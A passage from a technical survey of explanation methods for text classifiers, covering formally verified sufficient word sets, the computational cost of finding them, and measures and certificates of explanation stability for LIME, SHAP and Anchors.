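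Lopardo and colleagues suggest using the derivatives directly to get similar explanations faster and without the randomness of the search. This would require access to the model's gradients, which Anchors was designed not to need. The ranking alone would not guarantee any particular precision, so one would still have to add words in that order and test each set on fresh copies until a set met the threshold.

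## Word sets that are proved sufficient by formal verification

Anchors accepts a set of words if the prediction stays the same on a large enough share of randomly altered copies of the document. Formal verification instead proves that the prediction stays the same on every allowed copy. This proof requires the model's parameters, and researchers have obtained it for text models only when the networks are small.

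### Explanation as logical implication

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, object that most explainers are heuristics with no guarantee of quality. Their alternative writes the model as a set of constraints $\mathcal F$, the input as a list of facts $C$ (the first word is "food", the second is "is", and so on) and the prediction as a statement $\mathcal E$. An abductive explanation is a subset $C_m$ of the facts that implies the prediction,

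$$C_m\wedge\mathcal F\models\mathcal E,$$

and no longer does so if one removes any fact from it. This is the irreducible sufficient set that Huang and Marques-Silva used in their case against Shapley values.

A solver tests a candidate set by searching for an input that keeps the set's words in place but gets a different prediction. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the set is sufficient. A simple algorithm starts with all the words and tries to remove them from the set one at a time, letting the removed words vary. Suppose the input is "food is very good", the model requires both "very" and "good", and masking is the only allowed change. The solver confirms that "food" can vary, then that "is" can vary too. For "very", it returns the counterexample "food is UNK good", so "very" stays, and "good" stays for the same reason. One pass is enough, because a word that had to stay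 cannot become removable once more words vary.

The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tests the words. For the earlier review with seven positive words, any two of which secure the prediction, Anchors returns only one. The deletion algorithm returns two, but if it tests the words in reading order, it always returns the last two, although 20 other pairs would be just as valid. Ignatiev and colleagues found the same effect in images of handwritten digits, where testing pixels from the top left corner produced explanations made up of pixels at the bottom of the picture. They admit that such an explanation is logically correct but may give users no reasonable hint of why the model chose that class.

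### How often heuristic explanations fail this test

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), the same three researchers used a solver to check explanations from LIME and Anchors. The models, trained on five tables of personal and financial data, were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They call an explanation "optimistic" if some possible input matches it but gets a different prediction. They set LIME to return as many features as a valid explanation had needed, so that its explanations would be comparable.

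| Data | LIME, optimistic | Anchors, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Loans (lending) | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Re-offending (recidivism) | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Re-offending (compas) | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Credit (german) | 85.3% | 99.7% |

In a smaller example of such a failure, Anchors explained why a model classified a pit viper as a reptile by citing four features: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset has all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

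The toad is a good objection because it is a real case from the data. The percentages in the table are weaker evidence because a single counterexample is enough to fail an explanation, and the solver may use any combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person could have. An anchor with a true precision of 0.96 therefore counts as optimistic, even though it meets the 0.95 threshold that Anchors uses.

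### Bounded changes to word embeddings

A neural network first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. Searching all possible inputs does not work for text, because if a free word's embedding can take any value, some value will usually change the prediction. The only abductive explanation is then the entire text. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) therefore limits how far each word's embedding can move from its original value.

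Let $\mathcal B(w)$ be the set of points that the embedding of word $w$ may move to. For a text $t$ with words $F$, let $\mathcal B_E(t)$ contain every version in which the words in $E$ stay fixed and each other word moves anywhere within its own set. If $M$ is the model and $x$ the embedded text, then $E$ is a robust explanation when

$$M(x')=M(x)\quad\text{for all }x'\in\mathcal B_E(t).$$

An optimal robust explanation is a robust explanation with the lowest total cost $\sum_{w\in E}\mathcal C(w)$, where the user sets the cost of each word. If every word has the same cost, the optimal explanation is the shortest robust explanation.

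La Malfa and colleagues use two kinds of perturbation set. The first is a ball of all points within distance $\epsilon$ of the word's embedding. The second is a box around the word's $k$ nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. In each coordinate, the box runs from the lowest to the highest value among these neighbours.

A tiny invented network shows how much depends on this choice. It gives each word one number (0 for "food", "is" and UNK, 1 for "very", 2 for "good"), adds the numbers up, and predicts positive if the total is at least 2.5. Under masking, it behaves exactly like the rule that requires both "very" and "good". The full sentence scores 3, so the prediction can absorb a loss of 0.5. With a ball of radius $\epsilon$, every free word can lower the total by $\epsilon$, whichever word it is:

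| Radius | How many words can vary together | Shortest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.125 | All four | The empty set |
| 0.15 | Any three | Any one word |
| 0.2 | Any two | Any two words |
| 0.3 | Any one | Any three words |
| Above 0.5 | None | The whole text |

At a radius of 0.15, "food" alone is a provably shortest explanation, although the word contributes nothing to the total. The proof is valid, but it allows "is" to drop to −0.15, a value that no word in the example has. La Malfa and colleagues report that for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", at $\epsilon=0.1$ the shortest explanation is already the whole text.

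For the box, suppose that the two nearest neighbours of "very" are "really" (1.1) and "quite" (0.4), the two nearest neighbours of "good" are "great" (2.2) and "decent" (1.7), and all neighbours of "food" and "is" have the value 0. Releasing "very" can lower the total to 2.4, which overturns the prediction. Releasing everything except "very" can lower it only to 2.7, which doesn't. The optimal robust explanation is therefore "very" on its own. It excludes "good" because all the allowed replacements for that word are positive enough, but a reader who doesn't know this could conclude that "good" has no effect on the network's prediction.

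La Malfa and colleagues used the box for most of their experiments because $k$ is easier to interpret and tune than $\epsilon$, and because verification was faster.

### Finding the shortest set

The deletion algorithm finds a set that is no longer sufficient if any word is removed, but it may not be the shortest or lowest-cost sufficient set. La Malfa and colleagues adapted two algorithms that find an optimal set. Both repeatedly call a neural-network verifier, a program that either proves that no point in a region changes the prediction or returns a point that does.

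A network's non-linear units make it hard to verify. The most common one, ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues encodes each ReLU as two linear cases, with a binary variable that selects between them. A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of cases. Verifiers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the worst-case running time is still exponential in $n$.

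The hitting-set algorithm uses counterexamples to find the smallest sufficient set. If changing a group of words overturns the prediction, every sufficient set must contain at least one word from that group. The algorithm computes the smallest set that includes a word from every group found so far, and the verifier checks whether that set is sufficient. If it is, no smaller set can be. Otherwise, the new counterexample adds another group, and the algorithm repeats.

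In the running example under masking, the first candidate is the empty set. Suppose the verifier returns the counterexample "food is UNK good". Only "very" has changed, so the explanation must include it. The next counterexample, "food is very UNK", adds "good", and the third check proves that the two words are sufficient. If the verifier instead masks every free word each time, the algorithm may need eleven checks, because each counterexample rules out so few candidates. La Malfa and colleagues found that the basic algorithm often struggled to finish, so they added a search for counterexamples that change as few words as possible.

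Their other algorithm searches for the largest set of words that can vary together without changing the prediction, and returns the remaining words, which logicians call a minimum satisfying assignment. For each word, it tries both adding the word to the set and leaving it out, and it abandons a branch once the remaining candidates cannot make the set larger than the largest found so far.

Neither algorithm is always faster. For "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", the basic hitting-set method took 115 seconds, the version with the added search took 10, and the second algorithm took 0.4. For one misspelled tweet, the basic method timed out after two hours, the version with the added search took 159 seconds, and the second algorithm took 931.

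### High precision without robustness

La Malfa and colleagues then tested Anchors against their stricter standard. They used a language model to generate the replacement words. They used the verifier to check each explanation within a box around the nearest words, 15 for fully connected networks and 25 for convolutional ones.

| Network and texts | Average precision of anchors | Share that are robust |
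|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews (SST) | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews (SST) | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The two columns do not conflict, because a precision below 1 allows exceptions, while robustness requires the prediction to stay the same on every allowed text. Suppose a review has 25 words, the anchor contains two, and each of the other 23 can stay the same or be replaced by one of 15 neighbours. That gives $16^{23}$ texts, or about $5\times10^{27}$. If they are all equally likely, a precision of 0.996 means that the prediction changes on about $2\times10^{25}$ of them. Random sampling will seldom find one of these exceptions, but a verifier searches for them systematically.

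The box also contains points that random replacement can never produce. If two neighbouring words have embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box around them includes (0, 0) and (1, 1), which may not correspond to any word. La Malfa and colleagues found the low robustness surprising because the boxes are small compared with the range of replacements that Anchors samples. That comparison is reasonable for words, but Anchors never tests the other points in the box. Some of the failures may therefore occur only at points that no text can produce, and the published percentages do not separate these from failures on real words.

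The sample is also small, with 40 texts from each dataset, and deliberately includes extreme and difficult ones. If the percentages for the fully connected networks refer to all 40 texts, they represent five and three robust explanations. La Malfa and colleagues rightly note that Anchors was not designed to give this guarantee. The experiment shows that users can infer very little about the worst case from a precision close to 1, but it does not show that 90% of anchors are false.

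Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) found something similar for images in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. Only 25% of Anchors' explanations were sufficient on handwritten digits, 17% on traffic signs and 3% on small photographs, even though no pixel could change by more than 1% of the brightness range.

### Extending an explanation until it is provable

A failed explanation can still be a useful starting point. La Malfa and colleagues search for the smallest robust set that contains all of its words. Suppose a heuristic has returned "good" for the invented network with boxes. The verifier finds that "very" could fall to 0.4 and bring the total down to 2.4. Adding "very" fixes this, so the smallest extension is "very" and "good". The shortest explanation overall was "very" alone, so an extension can be longer than necessary, but it keeps the words the user has already seen.

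The repair method that Ignatiev and colleagues published in 2019 runs the deletion algorithm on the full input but tries to release the features in the heuristic explanation last. It needs only one solver call per feature, but it can discard parts of the original explanation. For the pit viper, it kept "no milk" and "no fins", dropped the other two features and added four new ones.

The opposite constraint, which bans certain words from the explanation, can reveal bias. If no robust explanation exists without a protected word, changing protected words alone can change the prediction. La Malfa and colleagues found that a network's prediction for one short text had no robust explanation without the name "Derrida". For another review, which mentioned Salma Hayek, they had to widen the box to the 375 nearest words to get a comparable result. A box that wide probably contains many words that are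 very different from the original, so this result is weaker evidence of how the network treats names in ordinary text.

### What the box includes and what it leaves out

The box contains every text made by replacing free words with any of their $k$ nearest neighbours, so the guarantee covers all these texts. Many will be ungrammatical or mean something else, because the algorithm changes each word independently. This makes the test stricter than necessary and can lengthen the explanation, but it does not invalidate the proof.

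The text changes that the box leaves out are a more serious problem. The network reads a fixed sequence of positions, and the guarantee applies only when "very" is third and "good" is fourth. It doesn't cover "very good food", which has the same meaning. It also doesn't cover inserting "not" before "very", deleting a word, replacing one word with a phrase, or using synonyms outside the nearest $k$. La Malfa and colleagues trained their embeddings on the sentiment task, which places words that move the prediction in the same direction close together, so a word's neighbours may share its sentiment more than its meaning. They leave perturbations beyond the embedding space to future work.

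*NLP Verification* (2024) describes a related problem with regions around whole sentences. Such a region may contain a sentence with the opposite meaning, and people can't easily tell which sentences it contains because the embedding cannot be inverted. The contents of a word-level box are easier to check, because one can go through the vocabulary and list the words inside it. Including that list with a guarantee on text would make the guarantee much easier to judge.

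### The cost of a proof

La Malfa and colleagues worked with networks of up to six layers and 20,000 parameters, and texts of up to 100 words. They used only five numbers for each word's embedding, as a compromise between accuracy and the ability to prove anything. The networks' accuracy on the IMDB film reviews was between 0.69 and 0.81. Some explanations from the less accurate networks contained words such as "film" and "and". The researchers attribute this to the classifiers.

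Running times vary greatly from text to text. The published figures for balls appear to give the midpoint of a range and half its width. If so, the hitting-set algorithm took between half a minute and almost two hours per text at $\epsilon=0.1$, and the other algorithm took between less than a second and 85 minutes.

A fast general method for finding the smallest sufficient set is unlikely to exist. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, for ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete when a fixed placeholder replaces the features outside the set. If the prediction must survive all changes to those features within a ball, the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, which researchers believe is harder because it combines a search over sets with a search over changes for each set. Approximation is also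 hard in the worst case. With placeholders and an input of $n$ features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, for any $\epsilon>0$, while returning the whole text already achieves a factor of $n$ whenever at least one word is needed.

The problem is still hard when the prediction only has to hold with high probability, as in Anchors. Bassan and colleagues show that finding the smallest set that meets this weaker requirement is $NP^{PP}$-hard, because even computing one probability exactly can be intractable. The weaker requirement also breaks the deletion algorithm. In the earlier example "slow but very good", the model returns 1 unless "slow" is present and "very" or "good" is missing. With random masking and no words protected, the prediction stays 1 with probability 5/8, but protecting "slow" reduces this to 1/4. Adding a word to a set can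 therefore lower the probability, so a set may contain a smaller one that qualifies even when no single word can be removed.

These are worst-case results, and recent methods have made progress on particular networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons that behave alike to build a smaller network, whose output is a range guaranteed to contain the original output. A set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails because the range is too wide, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

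*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) releases many features at once. Features that can each vary alone may not be able to vary together, as with the invented network at a radius of 0.3. FAME therefore computes a linear bound on how much each feature can reduce the model's margin, and releases features while their total loss stays within that margin. In the box example the margin is 0.5, and the possible losses are 0 for "food" and "is", 0.3 for "good" and 0.6 for "very". FAME's rule would release "food", "is" and "good" and keep "very". With two classes, sorting the losses solves this step exactly. For real networks, though, the bounds overestimate the losses, so the result can contain features that a more exact verifier would release.

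| Study | Network | Input | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2018 | One hidden layer, 15 or 20 neurons | 784 pixels | 53 seconds |
| La Malfa and colleagues, 2021 | Up to 20,000 parameters | Up to 100 words | Under a second to about two hours |
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | About 600,000 parameters | 1,024 pixels | 2.8 hours, down from 6.5 |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, 2026 | Convolutional, traffic signs | 1,024 pixels | 7 seconds, down from 185 |

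The rows are not directly comparable because the networks, allowed changes and computers differ. FAME was faster than the strongest earlier method, VeriX+, on all four networks in its main comparison, and its explanations were smaller on three. It also produced explanations for a small residual network, an architecture that exact methods could not handle. Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME supports discrete inputs, but they tested it only on images, not on text.

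### Transformers

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* includes one language test, on a small medical-safety classifier, where an explanation takes 0.66 seconds. The allowed changes apply to an embedding of the whole sentence, so the features in the explanation are apparently coordinates of that embedding, not words. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) does not use formal methods for transformers because the models keep growing, and instead uses methods with weaker guarantees. Verification of transformers is an active field (for example, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026). But finding a minimal explanation takes about one verification per word, and finding a shortest one may take many more. Nobody appears to have published verified minimal word sets for a transformer of practical size.

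A much weaker guarantee is possible for any model. If the only allowed change is to mask all the words outside the set at once, a single run of the model shows whether the set is sufficient. The guarantee then covers only that one artificial text. Checking every combination of masked words is feasible only when few words are outside the set.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues train the model to return a sufficient set along with its prediction. They tested this on IMDB film reviews with BERT, a transformer. When they masked every word outside the set, the prediction stayed the same for 98% of reviews, compared with 40% for explanations that Anchors gave for an ordinarily trained BERT. Much of this difference may come from length, because the sets contained 29% of the words on average and those from Anchors about 1%. When the other words were replaced with random ones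 instead, the trained model needed half the review to reach 96%, while Anchors reached 89% with about 1%. The training lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. These success rates were measured on test data and don't prove that the set for a new review is sufficient, although a user can check the masked version by running the model once more. The method also cannot explain a model already in use, because it has to train a new one.

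## Three kinds of stability, and what can be certified

For models too large to verify formally, several weaker guarantees require only repeated runs of the model, and most of them go by the name of stability. The name covers at least three properties, and an explainer can have one without the others:

| Property | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-run agreement | The random sample of perturbations | The explanation |
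| Rewording stability | The wording of the document | The explanation |
| Stability rate | The words added to the explanation | The model's prediction |

### Agreement between repeated runs

Repeat-run agreement is the easiest kind of stability to achieve. Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes it perfect, because LIME then draws the same copies every time. This doesn't make the scores more accurate, and it hides their noise from the user. Computing LIME's target exactly would remove the noise, but in the running example it would still give "food" the same wrong score, $-1/12$, on every run.

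Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranking one can trust the order. They run an explainer many times and treat each feature's scores as a distribution. The explainer is $k$-stable on an input if $k$ is the largest number of top features whose distributions all lie at least a chosen distance apart. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the distance is

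$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

which is 0 if they coincide and approaches 1 as they separate. Conti and colleagues ran LIME, SHAP and two other methods 50 times on each of 50 records from four tabular datasets. On two of the datasets SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run, so it received the maximum distance of 1 throughout.

They also prove that an explainer whose scores converge to the true importances will reach this maximum. The same argument works for scores that converge to wrong values, as long as no two of those values are equal. But an explainer does badly if it correctly estimates that two words are equally important. "Very" and "good" have the same Shapley value, so random estimates of the two overlap however many samples one takes, and $k$ stays at 1, its lowest possible value.

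Sampling noise is a problem in practice. In *S-LIME* (a different paper from Gaudel's *s-LIME*), Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one breast cancer record, with 1,000 perturbations per run. Only three features appeared consistently among the top five.

For text, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) first measured the noise in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* They explained predictions by BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT using between 1,000 and 7,000 perturbations, and compared each explanation with the one LIME gives at its default of 5,000.

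| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements labelled for gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of medical symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

On the film reviews, small changes in the number of perturbations gave clearly different explanations below about 4,000 perturbations, and adding more helped less and less after that. Burger and colleagues do not settle what causes the instability. Much of it is probably sampling error, which can reorder words with similar scores in a long review. Because LIME's scores converge, more perturbations would eventually settle the order of any two words with different target scores. The averages also make LIME look somewhat worse than it is at its default setting, because they include runs with as few as 1,000 perturbations.

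### How far rewording moves LIME's rankings

Burger and colleagues then used a program called XAIFooler to search for rewordings that changed LIME's explanation as much as possible. Each rewording had to keep the predicted class and stay close in meaning to the original, according to a sentence-embedding model. The program could replace about a tenth of the words, or three in short texts, but not the words LIME had ranked highest. Because this search tests the worst case, they also tried random replacements. They reran LIME on the unchanged text to see how much of the change in the explanation was noise.

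The table shows the share of top-ranked words that stayed top-ranked, averaged over the three models. The top-ranked words are the first five for film reviews, the first three for symptoms and the first two for gender bias.

| Texts | Unchanged text, LIME rerun | Random rewording | Worst rewording found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Symptoms | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Gender bias | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

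For film reviews, the worst rewordings displaced 27% of the top words, but rerunning LIME on the same text displaced 17%. Nearly two thirds of the apparent sensitivity to wording therefore occurred without any rewording. Random rewording displaced hardly more words than rerunning did. In the very short gender-bias texts, rewording caused most of the displacement, and random changes displaced almost as many words as those found by deliberate search.

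Ranks moved more than these shares suggest. Averaged over all datasets and models, the top words' positions shifted 128% more after the worst rewording than after a simple rerun. In one description of symptoms, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" (from "joint pain") from third place to eleventh, without changing the predicted disease. A doctor reading only the first few words of the explanation would have missed that symptom because of two changes with no medical content.

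Some of the rewordings made the texts less natural. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, roughly doubled for the film reviews and rose three- to fourfold for the symptom texts. In one tweet, the program replaced "think" with "thinking", which made the sentence ungrammatical. The tweet already contained "thinking" elsewhere, so the replacement merged two of LIME's features into one, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. The change in LIME's explanation was arguably correct.

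The study also can't separate instability caused by LIME from instability caused by the classifiers. A classifier's confidence can change even when its predicted class doesn't, and it may reach the same class for different reasons after a text is reworded. A faithful explanation should reflect such changes. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) has the same limitation. It tests six models, including versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and separately reports how often explanations change when the predicted label stays the same after the perturbation.

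Ordinary paraphrasing appears to have a modest effect on SHAP. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), a consistency score for SHAP explanations of BERT fell by 10% to 14% when the texts were paraphrased. On the test set of short film reviews, it fell from 0.110 to 0.095.

Explanations can also vary for reasons outside the text. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares explanations from copies of a model that differ only in the randomness of their training. On a very simple task, the explanations agreed almost perfectly, and slightly less well when the researchers shuffled the words of the training sentences. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found that the same chest X-ray classifiers ranked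 differently for stability depending on which of two explainers was used. Their experiment used images, but saying that a text model has stable explanations also means little unless one names the explainer.

### The similarity measure can decide the verdict

To say that an explanation changed by some amount, one needs a way of comparing two ranked lists of words. Jaccard similarity, the overlap measure from the tests of Anchors, ignores order. Burger and colleagues used rank-biased overlap in their search, which compares the first word of each list, then the first two, and so on:

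$$\mathrm{RBO}(A,B)=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d}\cap B_{:d}|}{d}.$$

Here $A_{:d}$ is the set of the first $d$ words in list $A$, and $k$ is the length of the lists. A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the top few words.

Suppose an explainer ranks the words of the running example as "very", "good", "food", "is". Two harmless changes get very different similarities, which are scaled here so that identical lists score 1:

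| Change in the ranking | Jaccard | RBO, $p=0.5$ | RBO, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very" and "good" swap places | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| "meal" takes the place of "food" | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

"Very" and "good" matter equally, so their order in the ranking is random, yet RBO with $p=0.5$ drops sharply when they swap places. The swap doesn't change Jaccard similarity, but replacing a word that has no effect on the model's output lowers it to 0.6.

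Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, tested how much this matters for verdicts about LIME. They repeated the search for rewordings on DistilBERT with different measures, and counted a success whenever the similarity of the two explanations fell to a chosen threshold. They also tried versions of the measures that give partial credit when a word's place goes to a synonym, such as "puked" for "vomit". At a threshold of 50%, the success rates were:

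| Measure | Gender bias | With synonym credit | Symptoms | With synonym credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, $p=0.5$ | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, $p=0.7$ | 28% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, $p=0.9$ | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

LIME therefore looks almost completely unstable or almost completely stable, depending on the row. The Jaccard figures are high largely because the measure counts the replaced words themselves as differences. If an explanation lists all eleven words of a text and someone replaces three, at most eight of the fourteen different words can match, so the similarity is at most 0.57 even if every score stays the same. Kendall's tau normally counts pairs of words that appear in opposite orders. The paper's formula instead counts the positions where the lists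 differ, so moving the last word to the top counts as a change at every position. That would explain the success rates near 100%, and a correct version might be much less sensitive.

Synonym credit removes the built-in penalty, but it assumes that the model treats synonyms alike. If a classifier's output depends on "vomit" but not on "puked", the explanation ought to change when one replaces the other. The credit is also based on embedding similarity, which can be high for words with opposite meanings. RBO is the most defensible choice for users who read only the first few words, although with a small $p$ the score will drop when tied words harmlessly change order.

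### Adding words to an explanation

The remaining property concerns the model's prediction when we mask every word outside an explanation $E$. If restoring a few of the masked words easily changes this prediction, the words in $E$ were not enough to determine it.

Let $\Delta_r(E)$ be the collection of word sets that contain $E$ and at most $r$ further words, including $E$ itself, and let $f(E)$ be the class that the model predicts when it sees only the words in $E$. The explanation is hard-stable with radius $r$ if

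$$f(E')=f(E)\quad\text{for every }E'\in\Delta_r(E).$$

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, introduced this condition under the name of incremental stability. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, relaxed it to a share, the stability rate:

$$\tau_r(E)=P\big(f(E')=f(E)\big),\quad E'\text{ drawn uniformly from }\Delta_r(E).$$

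For the explanation "good" and radius 1, there are four possibilities: add nothing, "food", "is" or "very". Only "very" changes the output, so the stability rate is 3/4. Other explanations of the same document compare as follows:

| Explanation | Output on these words alone | Rate, radius 1 | Rate, radius 2 | Rate, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very", "good" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "good" | 0 | 3/4 | 4/7 | 1/2 |
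| "food" | 0 | 1 | 6/7 | 3/4 |

"Food", which doesn't affect the model's prediction, is more stable than "good" at every radius. This is because the definition compares the prediction on each enlarged set with the prediction on $E$, and the prediction on "food" alone is 0, the opposite of the original prediction. Xue and colleagues have a separate condition, consistency, which requires $E$ alone to give the original prediction. A stability rate is hard to interpret without checking consistency, which takes one run of the model.

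When the radius covers all the remaining words and no word repeats, the stability rate gives every masked copy equal weight, as Anchors does. If the explanation is also consistent, the rate equals Anchors' precision under masking. Hard stability at that radius and consistency are together equivalent to sufficiency under masking. Stability adds the option of a smaller radius, which restricts the test to sets close to the explanation.

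Even so, the average mostly reflects the largest additions, because there are so many more of them. Take a text of 40 words with 10 in the explanation. At radius 5 there are 174,437 possible sets, of which 82% add exactly five words and only 30 add exactly one. All 30 of those one-word additions could change the prediction with almost no effect on the rate. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that computes a rate for each number of added words and takes the lowest, which would reveal such a case.

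### Certificates for a smoothed model

Xue and colleagues prove hard stability by changing the model. Their method, Multiplicative Smoothing or MuS, replaces a classifier with the average of its outputs over many randomly masked copies of the input, in which each word survives with probability $\lambda$. Restoring one more word affects only the copies in which that word survives, a share $\lambda$ of them, and changes the output on each by at most 1. Each class's average confidence therefore moves by at most $\lambda$ per word. With $r$ words added, the leading class can lose at most $r\lambda$ and the runner-up can gain at most $r\lambda$, so the prediction is safe up to the radius

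$$r=\frac{g_A-g_B}{2\lambda},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the smoothed model's two highest class confidences when it sees only the explanation. With the confidences on the full document, the same formula bounds how many words outside the explanation one can remove from the document.

This proof covers every addition up to the radius and holds for any classifier and explainer. Exact averaging over independent masks would take $2^n$ runs for $n$ words, but Xue and colleagues construct correlated masks that need only 64 runs in most of their experiments.

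The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, though, and smoothing can change the prediction. The confidence gap is at most 1, so the radius is at most $1/(2\lambda)$. Certifying even one added word requires $\lambda\le 1/2$, which means masking at least half the words on average. In the running example, "very" and "good" would then both remain unmasked in at most half the copies. If the masks are independent, both remain in at most a quarter, so the smoothed model labels "food is very good" as negative.

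The bound is also conservative. In the earlier review with seven positive words, any two of which are enough for the prediction, removing any five leaves the original model's output unchanged. If smoothing keeps or drops each word independently, the formula for the smoothed model gives a radius of at most 0.89 for removals for any $\lambda\le 1/2$, which is too small to certify the removal of even one word.

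Real classifiers can do better than these toy rules, partly because Xue and colleagues trained their models on masked inputs. They found that accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, most sharply for an older type of image network and less for transformers, including RoBERTa on tweets. When they searched for additions to an explanation that changed an image classifier's prediction, they often found none, even with additions covering up to half the input, far more than the formula could certify.

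### Certificates from sampling

Jin and colleagues estimate the stability rate directly, without changing the model. They draw $N$ sets at random from $\Delta_r(E)$ and compute the share $\hat\tau_r$ that preserves the prediction. Their first theorem, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees that $\hat\tau_r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\tau_r$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $N\ge\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the values in their experiments, 150 samples are enough.

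The second theorem covers the case in which no sample breaks the prediction. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the additions would break it, the chance that $N$ samples all miss them is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This is at most $\delta$ when

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 58.4. So if 59 sampled additions all leave the prediction unchanged, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of additions change it.

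Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but that overstates the result, because hard stability allows no exceptions. In the 40-word text with 10 words in the explanation, there are 466 sets within radius 2. If exactly one of them changes the prediction, 59 random samples will miss it 88% of the time.

In this case a user could run the model on all 466 sets, a reasonable amount of computation for a small classifier. That would prove hard stability at radius 2 for the original model, without smoothing or statistics. Sampling becomes necessary at larger radii, where exhaustive checking takes hundreds of thousands of runs or more.

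For language, Jin and colleagues tested RoBERTa on six tasks from TweetEval, a set of labelled tweets, and used the top quarter of the tokens as the explanation. They compared LIME, SHAP, two gradient-based methods and a random selection. On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates and every method beat random selection, but on RoBERTa the methods were "less distinguishable". The stability rate gives a user little reason to prefer one explainer to another for this kind of text. One possible cause is the weakness shown in the "food" example, that a set of unimportant words can have a high rate simply because the model's output on it rarely changes. The tweets are also short, and when a tweet ran out of words to add, the researchers repeated the last value at larger radii.

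Sampling gave stronger guarantees than MuS in most of the comparisons. On RoBERTa, MuS was competitive at small radii, but only with $\lambda=0.125$, which keeps one word in eight. Milder smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, and users can combine it with the sampling certificate.

Jin and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this improvement, but it is false as printed. It bounds the instability by adding up the effects of groups of words that lie wholly outside the explanation. In the running example, the only group effect is between "very" and "good". When the explanation is "good", that group lies partly inside it, so the sum is zero and the bound implies a stability rate of 1, but the true rate at radius 1 is 3/4. Including groups that lie partly inside the explanation corrects the bound, and smoothing still shrinks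 it by at least a factor of $\lambda$. The theorem also assumes that smoothing leaves the distance to the decision boundary unchanged, which is not true in general.

### Certified rankings

Another kind of certificate covers the ranking of the word scores. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) tests whether the features ranked highest in a random run also have the highest target scores. One procedure certifies the order of the top $K$ features, and another certifies only which features belong to the top $K$.

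Both compare the gap between two estimated scores with the sampling error. If $s_i^2$ and $s_j^2$ are the variances of the individual samples behind the scores $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$, separating the two features at error rate $\alpha$ takes roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2\big(s_i^2+s_j^2\big)$$

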